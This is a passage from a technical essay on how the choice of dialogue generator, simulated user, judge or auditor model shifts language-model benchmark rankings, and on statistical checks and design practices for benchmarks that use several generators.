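| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| tau²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
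| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The simulator with the best headline score, based on Claude Sonnet 5, had a tau of 0.44 with the real users' ranking, while SimulatorArena's had 0.67. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so the Sonnet 5 simulator put ten pairs in the wrong order and SimulatorArena's put six. The two did about equally well on the size of the gaps, as the published formula implies. SimulatorArena's simulator is therefore the better choice here for ranking agents, even though its simulated users were less lifelike.

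The evidence for that preference is modest, because one agent moving four places is enough to reverse four pairs. The two simulators also differ in method and model. The three profile-based simulators share a method but use different models, and their agreement scores range from 40 to 47, which gives a rough idea of how much the model matters.

The tau²-bench simulator's low score doesn't show that it misranks customer-service agents. It was designed to simulate customers with a specific request and a short list of facts, while these users developed their wishes over many turns. The reference is also limited because it relies on one language model to infer satisfaction from the messages, so a user who happily accepts broken software raises the agent's score.

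One pair of replays shows how a simulator can miss a real difference between agents. The user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while the other delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect."

Replaying real sessions may also favor agents that resemble the original one, because the user's profile comes from a conversation with that agent. In one session, the original agent chose two speech models, and the profile then listed them as the user's requirements. A new agent that makes a different but equally good choice could lose points.

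Reading the conversations may not reveal a biased simulator. People compared replays in which the simulated user favored one agent with normal replays. They scored 53% at picking out the biased one, counting "unsure" as half correct, which is barely better than guessing. Comparing the agents' ranking with the reference ranking did detect the bias, which lowered tau by 0.04.

### Does a simulator favor its own model?

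GLM-5.2 plays the customer in *J-tau* and is also one of the ranked agents. Before choosing it, Yano and colleagues tested three candidates for the customer role with three agents. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the conversations for mistakes by the customer, such as ignoring an instruction or revealing information too early. The table gives the percentage of conversations with a mistake serious enough to affect the result.

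| Simulator | GLM-5.2 as agent | Qwen3.5-397B as agent | Qwen3.5-9B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0 | 45.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3 | 52.3 | 41.7 |

As the simulated user, GLM-5.2 made the fewest serious mistakes with every agent, which is a good reason to choose it for that role. Yano and colleagues also conclude that it doesn't favor an agent that runs on the same model, because its error rate with the GLM-5.2 agent was no lower than with the others.

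The error rate can't support that conclusion because it counts both customer mistakes that help the agent, such as revealing an order number too early, and mistakes that hurt it, such as leaving too soon. The failures in the retail conversations are somewhat more informative. The GLM-5.2 customer caused the GLM-5.2 agent to fail 36 of these conversations, more than twice as many as it caused Qwen3.5-397B to fail, so that count shows no sign of favoritism. But the count leaves out any conversations in which the agent succeeded with the customer's help. Including them would require comparing the success rates of both agents with GLM-5.2 as the customer and again with Qwen3.5-397B as the customer.

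## What the rank correlations in these cases can and cannot show

Most of the experiments so far report a rank correlation. The table lists the coefficients, with a range where a team made several comparisons. Comparing them may not reliably show how well rankings hold when a different model writes the dialogues.

| Study | What changed | Evaluated models | Items | Rank correlation | Largest rank change | Is a generator ranked? |
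|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Writer of memory dialogues | 7 | 1,600 across three writers | rho 0.14 to 0.64 | 5 | One of three |
| *RankJudge* | Writer of conversation pairs | 21 | 652 and 107 | rho 0.92, tau 0.81 | 8 | Both |
| Xu and colleagues, Bemba to English | Writer and scorer of translation tests | 3 | 200 per test | rho −1 to 0.5 | 2 | All three |
| Park and colleagues | Writer of part of the patient records | 4 | 48 to 135 per task | rho −0.40 to 0.80 | 3 | Both |
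| Wei and colleagues | Writer of questions, and most of the articles | 13 | 475 to 479, and up to 50 | rho 0.74 to 0.86 | About 5 or more | The old one |
| Shin and colleagues | Writer of stories | 4 | 13,914 in the original | rho 1 | None | Both |
| Majurski and Matuszek | A model replaces human question writers | 15 | Questions on 600 passages | rho 0.56 to 0.97 | Unpublished | Some |
| Chang and colleagues | Simulated customer | 4 | 50 or 114 tasks, four attempts each | rho 0.4 to 1 | 2 | None |

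The rank changes in the results from Park's and Wei's teams follow from the correlation coefficients. For instance, with four models, a rho of −0.40 is possible only if one model moves three places.

Rank correlations (rho) range from −1 to 1 in the studies with three, four or seven models, but stay between 0.56 and 0.97 in those with 13 or more. This is partly because moving one model by the same number of places lowers rho less in a longer list. Longer lists also tend to include models of very different strength, which raises rho for reasons unrelated to which model writes the dialogues.

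Whether the ranking includes the models that generated the dialogues doesn't explain the differences either. Rho was 1 in Shin's experiment, which ranked both generators, but as low as 0.4 in Chang's, which ranked neither the simulators nor related models.

The table also lacks a column for the same-generator baseline, because only Wei's team published anything close to one.

### How often luck would do as well

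With only four models, no rank correlation can be significant at the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, not even the perfect agreement that Shin and colleagues found. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a one-in-24 chance (4.2%) of matching exactly, and a two-sided test counts the exact reverse as equally extreme, which doubles the probability to 8.3%.

Two rankings are less likely to agree closely by chance when they include more models. Spearman's rho between two unrelated rankings of n models averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1).

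| Evaluated models | Standard deviation of rho by chance | Lowest rho significant at 5%, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | None |
| 4 | 0.58 | None |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.786 |
| 13 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 21 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

With seven models, a rho of 0.786 means that the squared rank changes add up to 12. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 121 (2.4%) are at least that close to a given order, and another 2.4% are at least that close to its reverse.

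By this standard, none of the three direct comparisons between the generators in *EvolMem* is significant. Chance alone would produce a rho of 0.64 or more about 7% of the time. The rho of 0.96 between the ranking on DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues and the overall ranking is significant, but the overall ranking includes the results from those dialogues.

These correlations do not show that the three rankings are unrelated, because a test with only seven models has little power. If the true correlation between two generators' rankings were 0.7, an experiment of this size would reach the 0.786 threshold only about one time in three. The scores are also evidence against unrelated rankings. Llama-4-Maverick is last by a wide margin on all three sets, and three unrelated rankings of seven models would agree on last place only one time in 49.

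### Why zero is the wrong comparison

Stronger models tend to do better on almost any sensible test, so most people would expect two generators to produce related rankings. A significant correlation shows only that the two tests have something in common. With 21 models, a rho of 0.44 is significant, yet the typical model moves more than six places (root mean square change in rank).

GPT-4.1-mini's multiple-choice questions show how little the significance test can detect. The questions were too easy, but the rankings they gave for 15 models still correlated significantly with those from the human-written tests (rho = 0.56). Someone who looked only at the p-value would have accepted this generator.

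The better comparison is with the same-generator baseline that *RankJudge* lacked.

Suppose ten models take two tests, one written by the old generator and one by a new generator, and the squared changes in their ranks add up to 24. For ten models, rho is 1 − D/165, where D is that sum, so rho is 0.85. Now suppose the old generator writes another test of the same size, and the models' rankings on its two tests have a rho of 0.87, which corresponds to a sum of 22. The new generator has then added almost nothing to the rank changes, and 0.85 is about as much agreement as tests of this size can show.

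If the baseline is 0.98 instead, the squared changes in rank between the old generator's two tests add up to only 4, and the same 0.85 shows that the new test ranks the models quite differently. By the earlier formula for the effect of noise on a correlation, the true correlation is about 0.85/0.87 = 0.98 in the first case and 0.85/0.98 = 0.87 in the second.

This division assumes that both generators' tests are equally reliable, which may not be true. If two tests by the new generator correlate at only 0.77, noise alone would limit the correlation between generators to about √(0.98 × 0.77), which is also 0.87. Noise could then explain the 0.85, even though the old generator's baseline is 0.98. So each generator needs its own baseline, especially if one writes much easier questions.

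A single baseline correlation also depends partly on chance. Another test from the old generator might give 0.80 or 0.93 instead of 0.87, and without knowing that spread, nobody can tell whether a gap of 0.02, or even 0.05, is more than chance. Estimating the spread takes several repetitions or many random splits of one large test.

Baselines of this kind are rare, but *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) provides one for a different question. Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten models folders of public-service records, such as budget proposals and hospital staffing tables, mostly without telling them what to do. On one measure, how often a model wrote something or set itself a task, the ranking correlated with the ranking in a sandbox without such records (rho = 0.79). When they repeated one scenario under one prompt, the new ranking correlated with the original (rho = 0.85).

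The correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 are close, which suggests that the records made little difference to the order of the models. But the repetition had only 15 runs per model, whereas the main comparison had 180 runs with records and 75 without. A baseline with that many runs would probably be higher than 0.85, which would widen the gap to 0.79. The repetition also replaced one of the ten models, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the provider no longer offered Claude Sonnet 4.

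### How the choice of models raises rho

Suppose four strong models score within a point of each other, and a new generator changes their order from A, B, C, D to C, A, D, B. The rank changes are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so their squares sum to 10 and rho is 0. Three of the six pairs reverse, so tau is also 0, and the two tests agree on the order of these models no more than expected by chance.

If we add some much weaker models that finish behind these four, in the same order on both tests, D stays the same, but the number of models and the number of pairs that agree both increase.

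| Weak models added | rho | tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With eight weak models included, rho could reach 0.97 and make the benchmark's ranking look stable, although the order of the top four is as unsettled as before. A very strong model that comes first on both tests raises the coefficients just as much as a weak one. It settles first place, but not the order of the four models behind it.

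A real ranking shows the same effect on a smaller scale. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had 17 models build web applications, then replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.7 Flash while keeping the applications the same. The two rankings have a rho of 0.98 across all 17 models and 0.89 among the top seven.

The models also fall into two groups, with the top eight well ahead of the other nine under both judges. Of the 136 pairs of models, 72 have one member in each group. None of those pairs reversed, but six of the remaining 64 did. The share of reversed pairs is 4.4% overall but 9.4% within the groups, where the order was less certain to begin with.

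*RankJudge* also has a large gap in its ratings, with its three weakest judges at least 278 points below all the others. Even without the two generators, this gap leaves 48 of the 171 pairs of judges with almost no chance of switching order.

The right mix of models depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to know whether a small, cheap model comes anywhere near the leaders needs a wide range of models, and a high rho across that range is reassuring. That rho is nearly irrelevant to someone choosing between the three best models. A benchmark can serve both readers by reporting rho for all the models and again for the leading group, as long as the team picks that group before looking at the second generator's results.

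### Which rank changes to believe

A single rank correlation can't show which models really changed rank. Several studies use methods that can. Only their methods are relevant here, because the studies vary the measure, the surroundings, the judge, the selection of questions or the language, not the model that writes the dialogues.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations about self-treatment. In each, a user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announces a plan to treat it alone, and asks about medicines in three successive messages. They ranked the models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and again by how often the models gave in later after a safe first reply. The two rankings have a rho of 0.81 and a tau of 0.71, and they order four of the 28 pairs of models differently.

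To measure the uncertainty in the second ranking, they used a bootstrap. They drew 500 conversations at random from the original 500, so some came up several times and others not at all, and ranked the models again. They repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its rank interval. Each draw kept all eight models' answers to a conversation together. This matters because a hard conversation lowers most models' scores at once, so the differences between models are less noisy than the scores.

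The models' individual ranks are much more informative than the correlation of 0.81. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 take the first three places and Gemini 2.5 Pro is last, and the interval for each of these four models covers a single rank. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini could each be fourth or fifth, and Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek v4 Pro could each be sixth or seventh.

Three of the four reversals are probably real. They involve pairs whose order in the second ranking is secure, and in the first ranking these pairs are 8 to 29 percentage points apart, which is nearly three standard errors or more. The fourth reversal is between Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose order in the second ranking is uncertain.

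To check whether rank changes after a change of generator are noise, a team would repeatedly resample each generator's dialogues separately, rank the models on both samples and record how far each model moves. If the interval for a model's movement excludes zero, its rank change is unlikely to be noise. In *RankJudge*, the team would resample whole conversation pairs, because all the judges' verdicts on a pair depend on the same text.

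A bootstrap measures only the variation that comes from which items are in the sample. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated their scenario, Llama 3.1 8B went from producing something in 53% of its 15 runs to 100%. Resampling the first 15 runs would almost never give 15 out of 15, so something other than sampling noise may have changed between the two occasions. Only repeating the test can reveal such a change, which is a good reason to have a same-generator baseline as well as a bootstrap.

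### Shuffling the labels

Kozachek and Srivastava also used a permutation test to estimate how large the changes would be if the records made no difference. They pooled each model's runs with and without records, shuffled the "with" and "without" labels 10,000 times, and recalculated the change in the model's score each time. The real changes averaged 7.5 percentage points, while 95% of the shuffles gave an average of 3.6 or less.

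The models responded differently to the records, even though the ranking largely held. Qwen2.5-7B produced something 18 percentage points more often with records than without, and Llama 3.1 8B produced something 15 points less often. Readers could not infer changes this large from a rho of 0.79.

When the generator changes, the test needs an adjustment, because otherwise a shift in difficulty alone would register as a large change. Subtracting the average score of all the models on each dialogue removes this shift and leaves each model's lead or deficit on that dialogue. The shuffling should move whole dialogues, so that all the models' results on a dialogue keep the same label. The adjustment isn't perfect, because a very easy set also brings the models' scores closer together.

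The same shuffling can test the ranking itself. For *RankJudge*, one would pool the 652 and 107 conversation pairs, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, rank the judges on each set and compute rho. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how much agreement to expect if the writer made no difference. If fewer than 5% of the splits gave a rho of 0.917 (the published value) or lower, the choice of writer would be the likely cause. The test would take little extra work because the verdicts already exist. It could also replace the rough estimate of how many reversals among the other 19 judges are due to noise.

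### Pairs, top places and near-ties

Liu and colleagues report that 130 of 136 pairs of models kept their order. Without ties, this is equivalent to a tau of 0.91, but readers can understand it without knowing what tau means. Liu and colleagues add that three of the six reversed pairs were less than 0.04 apart, while the first- and last-place models were 2.7 apart. These gaps are more informative than tau, because a reversal between such close models has little practical importance.

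They also compare their benchmark with people's choices between two applications, and break down the overall agreement of 85% by how far apart the benchmark's scores were. The benchmark matched people's choices on 48 of the 65 closest pairs, or 74%, and on 49 of the 50 pairs with a gap of at least 0.75. A similar breakdown for two generators would show how large a lead must be before readers can expect it to hold when the generator changes.

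Top-k agreement counts how many of the best k models on one test are also among the best k on the other. The rankings from Liu and colleagues' two judges share all of the top four models and four of the top five. In *EvolMem*, only Mistral-Large is in the top three on both DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues and GPT-4.1's. Two random selections of three models from seven would share 1.3 on average (k²/n), so this overlap is no better than chance.

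The measure has a weakness, since a model that slips from third to fourth counts as a complete miss when k = 3 but not when k = 4. Ranks alone can also make a wrong choice look more serious than it is. A developer who picked Gemini-3-Pro because it led on DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues would have the fourth-best model on GPT-4.1's, but would lose only 0.9 points there. A developer who picked Kimi-K2 based on GPT-4.1's dialogues would lose 4.4 points on DeepSeek-V3.2's.

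Many pairs of models with close scores swap ranks whatever change is made to the test, so reversals among these pairs need a separate baseline. Zheng and Yang fixed their list of near-ties in advance, then compared the reversals on their selected half of each benchmark with those on 1,000 random halves.

On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, 33.8% of the near-ties reversed, compared with 34.7% in a typical random half, so the selection of questions had no detectable effect. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam in many subjects, 47.1% reversed, compared with 18.5% in a typical random half, so the selection clearly mattered. A test of two generators could make the same comparison, with fresh sets of dialogues from the old generator in place of the random halves.

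None of these measures replaces the scores. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026), six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and a judge scored the dialogues for coherence. The paper reports nearly all the rank statistics a reader could want, including tau, bootstrap intervals, the number of reversed pairs out of 15, and permutation tests. Tau is −0.06 between the Estonian and Hungarian rankings and −0.17 between the Finnish and Hungarian ones, and the paper concludes that judgments of coherence break down from one language to another.

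The average scores in the same paper give almost the same order in all three languages. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are always the top two, within 0.02 points of each other and just below the maximum of 3. Llama 3.3 70B is always third and Mixtral fourth. Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B are always the last two, but their order switches in Hungarian. Because the paper prints these averages, readers can recalculate tau from them. For both comparisons it is between 0.73 and 0.87, depending on which of the top two is ahead in Hungarian, where their printed scores are equal. The reported coefficients don't match this, so they must come from some other calculation or from a mistake.

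## How to build a benchmark with several generators

Rank correlations and permutation tests can reveal a generator's effect in a finished benchmark. A team still building a benchmark can reduce that effect by dividing the dialogues among several generators. How much this helps depends on what goes into a score.

### What a score is made of

Take a model's average score on the items from one generator. A simple way to break it down is

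score = general level + model strength + generator difficulty + model-by-generator interaction + item noise.

The general level is the average over all models and generators, and the other terms are departures from it. If models A and B both answer generator g's items, the gap between them is

gap = (strength of A − strength of B) + (interaction of A with g − interaction of B with g) + noise.

The general level and the generator's difficulty are the same in both models' scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. This works only if both models are tested on the same items.

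The interaction between the generator and the tested model doesn't cancel when two models' scores are subtracted. If its standard deviation is s and the interactions are independent, it adds an error with standard deviation s√2 to the gap between the two models. Averaging over G independent generators divides the variance of this error by G, so its standard deviation falls to s√(2/G).

Suppose s is 3 points, the benchmark has 900 items in total, and a model's score on a single item has 30 points of random variation of its own.

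| Generators | Items from each | Error in the gap from interaction | Error including item noise | Chance that a model with a true 3-point lead comes out behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 14% |
| 9 | 100 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7% |

More items from the same generator would hardly reduce the total error, because they reduce only the noise. With 3,600 items from one generator, the total error is still 4.3 points.

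Anand (2026) makes the same argument about judges in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 judgments. A judge's tendency to favor some models is also an interaction, and only more judges can average it out. Reliability here means the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from real differences in strength. On MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, a single current judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of items, while five judges reached it with 30 items.

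For generators, the corresponding limit is also the expected correlation between scores from two different generators when item noise is negligible. If the models' strengths have a standard deviation of 6 points and the model-generator interaction has a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 36/(36 + 9) = 0.80. Averaging over three generators divides the interaction variance by three, so two benchmarks with three generators each would have an expected correlation of 36/(36 + 3) = 0.92.

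### How large the interaction is in practice

You can estimate the interaction from a table of scores by model and generator. Each score's residual is the score minus its model's average and its generator's average, plus the overall average. The sum of the squared residuals divided by (models − 1) × (generators − 1) gives the combined variance of the interaction and item noise. Subtracting the noise variance leaves the interaction variance.

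The retail scores in the Amazon report, which cover four agents and three simulated customers, have a combined variance of 13.4. Chance variation in 456 conversations accounts for about 3.9 of that, which leaves an interaction with a standard deviation of about 3 points, as in the example. For the telecom scores, the interaction's standard deviation is about 2 points. The airline domain has fewer conversations, and chance alone could explain all of its combined variance.

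The six models with exact scores in *EvolMem* have a combined variance of 1.6. Under the earlier rough assumptions about that benchmark, noise would account for 1.5 of that, so the true interaction could be close to zero.

These estimates are imprecise because a few models and three generators are too few to estimate a variance well. The retail figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points, and the *EvolMem* figure from 0 to about 2. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the problem with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. With only three models as raters, the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A small pilot is therefore weak evidence that one generator is enough.

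### Why generators from one family help less

The division by G assumes that each generator's interactions are independent of the others'. Generators from one family probably share habits of style and content, so they may favor the same models. If their interactions correlate at c, the error in the gap becomes

s√(2(1 + (G − 1)c)/G).

With s = 3 and c = 0.5, three generators leave an error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.4 if they were independent. Nine leave 3.2, compared with 1.4. Adding more generators can't reduce the error below 3.0 points, which is the error with two independent generators.

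There is some evidence of this kind of dependence among judges. In an experiment with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them, after allowing for how each judge used the scale. But mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed. Judges from one family agree with each other more, so a panel of them can look reliable even when they all share a bias. Kishore warns of the same problem with models trained on overlapping data, whose shared flaws count as signal and raise the reliability estimate.

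None of the studies above measured this correlation for generators. Choosing generators from different families is still sensible, since it takes little extra effort and could help a lot.

### The same seeds and plans for every generator

Giving all the generators the same seeds and outlines helps separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the topics. It also lets a team compare two versions of the same dialogue, which is less noisy than comparing two unrelated samples.

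Mendonça and colleagues used such a crossed design in their chatbot benchmark. Every chatbot talked with both simulated users in the same 400 scenes in each of six languages. The published comparison pools the results from the two simulated users, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots' ranking depends on which one is used, but the design makes that easy to check.

A drawback of shared plans is that every dialogue depends on the model that made them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) studied planning and dialogue writing separately in *Bloom*, a tool that generates tests of model behavior. When different models invented questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant.

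In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that ran the conversations. They compared a model told to become increasingly cheerful with the same model without that instruction. On a ten-point scale, the two differed by about 6 points when most models ran the conversations, but by only 1 when GPT-5 did. Both the planner and the writer can therefore affect the result.

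A benchmark can average over planners and writers by pairing every planner with every writer. For example, three planners each make 100 outlines, and three writers each turn all 300 outlines into dialogues. This gives 900 dialogues from nine pairs, and comparing scores across the pairs shows how much the planner and the writer each matter. If the budget allows only one planner, it should be a person or a model that isn't being ranked.

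### Equal numbers after filtering

If 300 dialogues from one generator survive the filter, 100 from a second and 50 from a third, a plain average over all 450 gives the first generator two-thirds of the weight. The effective number of generators, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then about 2.0 instead of 3.

If the generators' sets differ in size, averaging the scores within each set and then weighting the sets equally corrects the imbalance, but the score on the smallest set is still noisy. A better solution is to keep generating dialogues until every generator has filled the same quota. The quotas should also cover each type of question so that every set tests every ability. Two of the sets in *EvolMem* apparently had no questions for at least one ability.

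Mendonça and colleagues similarly balanced a smaller set of 100 dialogues per language for human annotation. They started with one problem-free dialogue for each pairing of simulator and chatbot, then added dialogues with each kind of problem while keeping the chatbots and the overall quality scores balanced.

Quality control can also make the generators more alike. In the same project, Gemini 2.0 Flash checked every message from both simulated users and sent unsuitable ones back for rewriting. This probably improved the messages, but the researchers acknowledge that it held both simulators to one model's standard of a natural user. A checker that looks only for clear faults, such as the wrong language, would keep more of the variety the second simulator was meant to add.

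### A panel as the filter

Filtering with a single model can put that model at a disadvantage, as may have happened to DeepSeek-V3.2 in *EvolMem*. Using a panel of models spreads this effect among them, and using only models that aren't being ranked keeps it from directly affecting any ranked model.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that generates tests of safety, security and privacy. As the system writes, a panel of three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families tries each candidate question. The generator uses the results to avoid questions that are trivially easy or impossible and to favor those that separate strong models from weak ones. Deniz and colleagues also tested how much the choice of panel matters.

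The team then regenerated the safety test with a much stronger steering panel of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The new panel refused 76.8% of the prompts on average, compared with 58.6% for the old one, but the two finished tests ranked models similarly, with a tau of 0.928. For a test of factual errors, tau was 0.969.

The safety result is more informative than most because the team also ran the original pipeline three times, which provides a same-generator baseline. The published stability score of 0.966 corresponds to an average tau of 0.932 between those runs. Changing the panel therefore reordered the models about as much as rerunning the original pipeline did.

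This doesn't mean that any filter will work, because the team used the same generator, tried only one alternative panel, and used that panel only to guide the writing. The same separate group of models helped select the final questions both times. All three models in the stronger panel were also ranked. Leaving them out of the ranking made no difference on the factual test (tau of 0.970), but Deniz and colleagues don't report the same check for safety.

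Filtering out items that one particular model answers correctly can change the order of the ranked models within one generator's set. Filtering out items on which every ranked model gets the same score can't, because those items don't contribute to any gap between the models.

### Keeping the judge separate

The judge should be neither a generator nor a ranked model. In translation experiments by Xu and colleagues, models gained a larger advantage from scoring the answers than from writing the test. Removing the writer's influence would therefore leave the larger problem in place if a ranked model still scored the answers. Scoring with an answer key or a program, where possible, avoids this problem.

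If a language model has to judge, using only one judge limits how much adding generators can reduce error. Suppose the model-by-judge interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and the model-by-generator interaction has one of 3. Leaving item noise aside, going from three generators to nine with one judge lowers the standard error of the gap between two models only from 3.7 to 3.2 points. Keeping three generators and using three judges lowers it to 2.9.

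Three judges needn't cost three times as much as one if they take turns marking items, as in *CyclicJudge* (2026), instead of each marking everything. For a ranking, the same judge should mark all the models' answers to a given item, so that a strict judge lowers all their scores alike. The judges should also rotate separately within each generator's set. Otherwise the strictest judge might mark most of one generator's items, and it would be impossible to tell whether low scores came from harder items or a stricter judge.

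Judges disagreed far less about which systems were strong when Anand asked them which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score from 0 to 5. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders.

### How much the auditor matters

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of the different roles in safety audits. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model acts as a live user simulator and probes the evaluated model over several turns, and a judge then grades the conversation. In the main experiment, models of different sizes from the Qwen3.5 family filled all three roles, and each evaluated model came in a normal version and one with its refusals removed. The experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios and ten runs of each combination.

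The researchers measured each role's influence with partial eta squared, which was 0.52 for the evaluated model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. It is tempting to read these as 52%, 28% and 25% of the variance, but they add up to more than 1. Partial eta squared compares a factor only with the variance that none of the factors explains:

partial eta squared = factor variance / (factor variance + unexplained variance).

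Converted into shares of one total, the figures are roughly 38% for the evaluated model, 14% for the auditor, 12% for the judge and 36% unexplained. (The conversion is approximate because the researchers left out combinations in which the auditor or judge was smaller than the evaluated model.)

Even the auditor's 14% doesn't measure how much the auditor reorders models. The calculation assumes that each auditor makes the test harder or easier by the same amount for every evaluated model, and that amount cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Any auditor effect that differs between models is in the unexplained part, together with the variation between runs.

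The scores provide better evidence of an interaction. When the much stronger GPT-5 was the auditor, the score gaps between all the safety-trained models nearly disappeared. With GPT-5 added as an auditor and judge, partial eta squared was 0.46 for the evaluated model, 0.39 for the auditor and 0.18 for the judge. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the auditor is the most important design choice and should match the ability of the models being tested.

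A pilot should check that each generator's items, including fixed dialogues, spread out the models' scores, regardless of how the generator itself ranks on other benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini's questions were too easy to separate models, and an overly aggressive auditor makes the test too hard to separate them.

### Generators that are also in the ranking

The cleanest solution is to leave the generators out of the ranking, or to choose generators that nobody needs to rank. But the strongest models are often both the best generators and the models readers most want to compare.

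The alternative is to score each model only on items that other models wrote. This removes generator self-preference, but the models are no longer tested on the same items. In this invented example, models A, B and C each wrote a set of items, and D wrote none. The true strengths of A, B, C and D are 70, 71, 72 and 71. A's items are 6 points easier than average, C's are 6 points harder, and each generator gains 3 points on its own items.

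| Model | A's items | B's items | C's items | Average of all three | Others' items only | Others' items, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 70 | 64 | 71 | 67 | 70 |
| B | 77 | 74 | 65 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| C | 78 | 72 | 69 | 73 | 75 | 72 |
| D | 77 | 71 | 65 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The plain average gives every generator an extra point, so A ties with D although D is stronger. Excluding the items a model wrote from that model's score distorts the comparison more. A loses the easiest set and falls 4 points behind D, while C loses the hardest and moves 4 points ahead of D.

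The adjustment uses D because it wrote none of the items, so its scores of 77, 71 and 65 show how difficult each set is. Adding 6 points to every score on C's items and subtracting 6 from every score on A's recovers the true strengths. In a real benchmark, the average of several uninvolved models should replace D, because any single model can do unusually well or badly on a particular generator's items. If every ranked model is also a generator, the team can instead fit strengths and difficulties to the whole table by least squares, leaving out the cells in which a model is tested on its own items. This fit needs at least three generators.

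The adjusted scores are less precise than scores from outside generators. With an interaction of 3 points and three generators that are also ranked, the error in the gap between two of them is about 3 points, even if the adjustment uses many uninvolved models. With three outside generators, the error would be 2.4 points. It is therefore better to use only outside generators when good ones exist, and leaving out each model's own items is a reasonable second choice.

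If a pilot shows an advantage for a whole model family, the same method can leave out all the items that family wrote. For example, GLM-5.1's second place in *DynamicMCPBench* depended on tasks from its own family. A ranked model that also planned or filtered the dialogues is a harder case because it influenced every item, so leaving out the affected items would leave nothing to score it on.

### Cost, quality and disagreement

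A benchmark can use several generators without containing more dialogues than one generator would need. Item noise depends on the total number of items, so a team can split 900 dialogues among three generators and pay about the same to run the evaluated models. How a fixed budget is divided can matter a lot. In Kishore's simulation, five repeated ratings from one model with one prompt raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each gave 0.88.

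Live conversations take more compute because the simulator has to run again for every evaluated model. In SimpleAudit, a run used 422,000 tokens on average, of which the auditor used 34% and the judge 18%. Dividing the runs among several auditors of similar price leaves this total about the same, but replacing the local auditor and judge with GPT-5 raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Quality control can add even more. Mendonça and colleagues had a model check every simulated message in a loop, which roughly quadrupled the number of model calls. Human spot checks also increase with the number of generators, since each generator needs a large enough sample of its own.

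Weaker generators can lower the quality of the whole set, so it is worth screening candidate generators against human-written items first. A team should also avoid the common practice of rescaling each generator's scores to the same spread before averaging. If the models' scores on a set that is too easy span only 2 points, with 1 point of noise, stretching them to span 10 points raises the noise to 5 points.

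The most serious objection to averaging scores across generators is that the average hides how much the scores differ. A model that scores 80, 70 and 60 with three generators has the same average as one that scores 70 with each, but it is a much riskier choice for someone whose users resemble the third generator's simulated users. Publishing the separate scores partly solves this problem.

The disagreement should also widen the margins of error. With G generators, the standard error of the gap between two models is √(2V/G), where V is the combined variance of interaction and noise from the earlier calculation. For ten models and three generators with the values in the first example, V is 12 and the standard error is 2.8 points. The 95% margin is about ±6 points, allowing for the fact that V is an estimate. Leads smaller than that may not hold with other generators.

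Many published claims would fail such a test. Anand calculated the smallest difference that MT-Bench can detect with one judge, compared it with 17 improvements that papers had reported on the benchmark, and found that all 17 were smaller.

### What to report

Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with a language model as judge found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Small settings are also worth recording, because they can change a ranking. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how strongly they favored themselves, and repeated the test with the evaluator model set to four levels of reasoning effort. Agreement among the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W (from 0 to 1), was only 0.38 (an average rho of 0.17). When they varied the length of the conversations, W was 0.63 (an average rho of 0.51).

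A short report on a benchmark with several generators could follow this template.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Generators | Exact versions, dates of use, prompts and reasoning settings |
| Seeds and plans | Their source, the planner, and whether every generator received the same ones |
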